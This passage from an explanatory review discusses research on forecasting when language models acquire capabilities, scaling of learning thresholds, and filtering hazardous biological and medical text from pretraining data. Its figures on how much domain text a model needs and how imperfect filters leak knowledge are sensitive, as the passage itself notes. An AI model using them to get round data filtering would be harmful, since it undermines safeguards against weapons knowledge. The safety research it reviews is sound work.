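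Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check, for a difficult programming benchmark called APPS. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of its problems. The method put the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval from 250 billion to 500 billion. The loss at that threshold was 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers would still count a forecast that was off by 0.1 nats as a success, but at that scale such an error means a factor of roughly two to three in model size.

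It isn't clear why finetuning works. It may speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. Either way, it is unlikely to help with a domain that the small model hasn't learned. If a model has stored none of a million biographies, finetuning it on a few hundred of them cannot reveal the rest. When O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text from pretraining and then finetuned the models on 305 million tokens of it, the models still resisted acquiring the knowledge. Snell and colleagues often needed only a few hundred examples to move a threshold, but that is probably because pretraining had already supplied most of what the task required.

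### Signals inside a training run

Some researchers look for internal changes that come before a capability. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tracked RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's internal representations occupy:

RankMe = exp(−Σ s_i log s_i)

The s_i are the singular values of a matrix of representations, scaled to add up to one. RankMe is 1 if all the representations lie along a single direction, and 10 if they spread equally over ten.

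Billa trained models with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, including sorting, addition and multiplication. RankMe collapsed within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. On hard tasks, accuracy passed 50% only after the collapse in every case Billa tested. The models learned easy tasks during the collapse, so there was no warning for those tasks.

The perfect record on hard tasks is less useful than it sounds, because the collapse happened early for every task and model size, so anything a model learned late was bound to come after it. The collapse also happened in a model that never properly acquired the capability. On a logical deduction task, RankMe fell to 7.8 in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and to 6.8 in the one with 410 million. The larger model eventually reached 50% accuracy, while the smaller one peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Billa concludes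 that RankMe can be used to predict whether a capability will emerge, though not when, but these two models suggest that it cannot reliably be used to predict either.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used a more specific signal and a stricter test. Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding where it occurred before. Models acquire it after one of their attention heads learns to look at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in random seed, which Baherwani and colleagues showed can change when a capability appears. The models acquired induction in nearly the same order as they formed this head, with a Spearman correlation of 0.977. In the median run, the head formed 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training steps needed to reach induction. A rule based on training loss ranked the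 models equally well but predicted induction only 50 steps ahead.

Howe then published the forecasting rule before training new models. The forecast interval contained the actual step in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. Howe also trained models that could not acquire induction, for example by removing all repetition from the data. The rule raised no false alarms on these at first, but it did so in all 10 runs on a language Howe later designed to make looking at the previous token useful for another reason. Combining the head with an early change in the model's behavior eliminated these false alarms.

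Halving the learning rate made the gap between the signal and induction 2.3 times longer, so a fixed number of steps does not carry over to other settings. A ratio worked better, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appeared. For a signal at step 500,000, this rule would forecast induction at about step 595,000, with an interval from 555,000 to 680,000. The ratio rule was correct in all five runs of another preregistered test.

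These checks are stricter than usual, but one person ran them, on tiny models, with a single capability whose precursor was already known. The preregistration is in Howe's own repository, not a third party's. As Howe acknowledges, most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and a frontier developer has no set of comparison runs in which the capability cannot form. The warning also comes after about 84% of the steps needed to acquire the capability. That could be early enough to pause a run, but it is too late to help choose the mixture, which the developer has to do before the run starts.

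### How far the threshold moves

Forecasting the threshold before a frontier run requires knowing how it changes with model size. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.152 for the relationship between a fact's threshold frequency and model size, and predicted 1.283 from the loss on web text.

| Increase in model size | Fall in threshold frequency, exponent 1.152 | Fall in threshold frequency, exponent 1.283 | Ratio between the two |
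|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14 times | 19 times | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 200 times | 370 times | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 2,900 times | 7,100 times | 2.5 |

The last row covers the increase in size from a 410-million-parameter proxy to a model about as large as the largest Llama 3. If a fact is 2,900 times too rare for the proxy to learn, the measured exponent implies that learning it takes a model 1,000 times larger, while the predicted exponent implies one about 490 times larger, so the required sizes differ by a factor of two.

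Both exponents come from the same experimental set-up, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the gap between them. With α = 0.35, the value used in the scaling-law example at the start, the exponent would be 1.35 and the threshold would fall 11,000-fold. Gu and colleagues attribute the different slopes they found between model families to architecture and training data. A developer would therefore have to measure the exponent for their own models and corpus.

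Mixture-of-experts models add a larger uncertainty. The models that Gu and colleagues trained use all their parameters on every token, while Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. A developer applying the law has to decide which number to use as the model's capacity, and the choice changes the forecast threshold frequency by a factor of 34 with the smaller exponent and 51 with the larger one.

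Other kinds of threshold may not follow this law. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments with number sequences, the threshold rose with model size, so a developer using this law would have extrapolated in the wrong direction.

### Matching the proxies to the target

Developers usually correct for repetition by shrinking the pool of scarce text. This makes each remaining fact more common within its domain, which can move the threshold they are trying to find. If a developer keeps a tenth of the facts and doesn't adjust for this, the forecast threshold will be about ten times too low.

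Leaving the pool whole causes less trouble here than in ordinary mixture experiments, because the proxy's higher share of domain data more than offsets its shorter training. Suppose the target's critical ratio is 0.01%, and the proxy has a thousandth of its parameters and training tokens. The law puts the proxy's critical ratio at 22% or 41%, depending on the exponent. At that ratio the proxy draws 2.2 or 4.1 times as many tokens from the domain as the target does, and makes that many times as many passes over it. At the target's ratio, the proxy would make only a thousandth as many passes as the target.

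The proxies also have to train long enough. Near the threshold, models need many more steps to learn the same facts, so a developer relying on short runs could overestimate the critical ratio. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern of transitions under other learning rates and batch sizes, but tuning could still shift where each transition falls, and a forecast depends on that exact location.

A flawed test can produce an apparent threshold. WMDP-Bio has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. A small model that learned to do this would appear to have acquired a dangerous capability. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare their lengths.

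### Whether the error is small enough

A developer can tolerate more error in the forecast when the planned mixture is farther from the threshold. Suppose the critical ratio is 22% for a 410-million-parameter proxy. For a model 1,000 times larger, the two exponents give critical ratios of 0.010% and 0.004%. In a run of 15.6 trillion tokens, as long as Llama 3's, these ratios amount to 1.6 billion and 630 million tokens. Both forecasts predict that the model will learn the domain if the corpus contains 5 billion tokens from it, but not if it contains 100 million. The predictions differ only for amounts between 630 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

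A developer who wants the capability can include more than 1.6 billion tokens of the relevant text. One who wants to prevent it has to stay below 630 million, preferably by a wide margin, and has to count those tokens to know. Counting them is difficult when the limit is 0.004% of the corpus and the text may be scattered through documents about other subjects.

These figures assume that the developer has located the proxies' thresholds exactly. Suppose instead that they measure the thresholds of models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, each with an independent error of 10%, and extrapolate a straight line on logarithmic axes. For a model a thousand times the size of the larger one, the predicted threshold would typically be off by a factor of 1.9. Using 14 million parameters for the smaller model would reduce this to 1.4, but a model that small would need more than 90% of its training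 text to come from the domain. The steps of ten percentage points that Gu and colleagues used would be too coarse to measure a threshold with even a 10% error.

For a large collection of facts, errors of this size may be acceptable. For a single skill, the random seed adds further uncertainty.

### Removing hazardous topics

Developers can remove hazardous text before training. Gu and colleagues' law implies that an imperfect filter raises the size at which a model learns the topic, but that a large enough model would still learn it. If a filter removes 99% of a topic evenly, each remaining fact is 100 times rarer, and a model has to be 36 to 54 times larger to learn it. If it removes 99.9%, the model has to be 220 to 400 times larger.

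O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens with and without such a filter. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On the version of WMDP-Bio that rates each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not suffer. They could still answer when the prompt included a passage with the relevant information. All the models were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger model would have learned more from the text that remained.

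*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a smaller effect than *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline, so the models presumably kept most of their advantage over guessing. The difference between the two results could come from the filters, the tests or the models.

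Only Rathi and Radford measured how the effect changed with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. One method removed whole documents, and another replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder and left them out of the training loss. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text.

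The effect of both filtering methods grew with model size. An unfiltered model needed about 30 times less compute to predict medical text as well as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering, and over 7,000 times less to match one trained with token filtering. Since compute grows with the square of model size in these experiments, the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models with 330 million parameters (document filtering) and 21 million (token filtering). The 21 million figure is less certain because it is below the size of the smallest model in the main experiments, so it probably depends on extending the unfiltered curve.

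Under the threshold law, this trend could reverse at frontier scale, even though a developer who extrapolated it would expect filtering to work even better there. While the remaining medical text is too rare for the filtered models to learn from, the unfiltered models pull further ahead as they grow. Once a filtered model is large enough to learn from what the filter missed, it would start to catch up. Rathi and Radford also suggest that larger models might learn dangerous capabilities from a few samples that slip through. In models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering could look steadily more effective whether or not the trend later reverses.

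Their tests of classifier errors suggest that the remaining text matters. When they randomly flipped some of the filter's labels, even a small rise in a low error rate made filtering much less effective. The models in that test had up to 521 million parameters.

The benchmark results show no trend. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance, while the unfiltered model did better. Rathi and Radford also tried smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak for a developer to tell from these tests whether filtering had worked.

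### What developers have published

Developers' warnings in 2025 were much vaguer than the forecasts described here. O'Brien and colleagues quote three. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro over "the next few months" could reach its critical level for helping novices cause harm. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

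Google DeepMind's warning is about later versions, while the other two are about models that were ready for release. None of the quoted passages gives a model size or an amount of data at which the capability would appear. Several developers had also mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had described precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

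Outsiders could check a forecast that named the capability and the test and gave the critical ratio at each proxy size, the predicted ratio for the target with an interval, and the domain's share of the planned mixture. Developers could publish all this before a run without releasing the data. For a hazardous topic, though, they might withhold the ratios, because others could use them to work out how much text a model needs.
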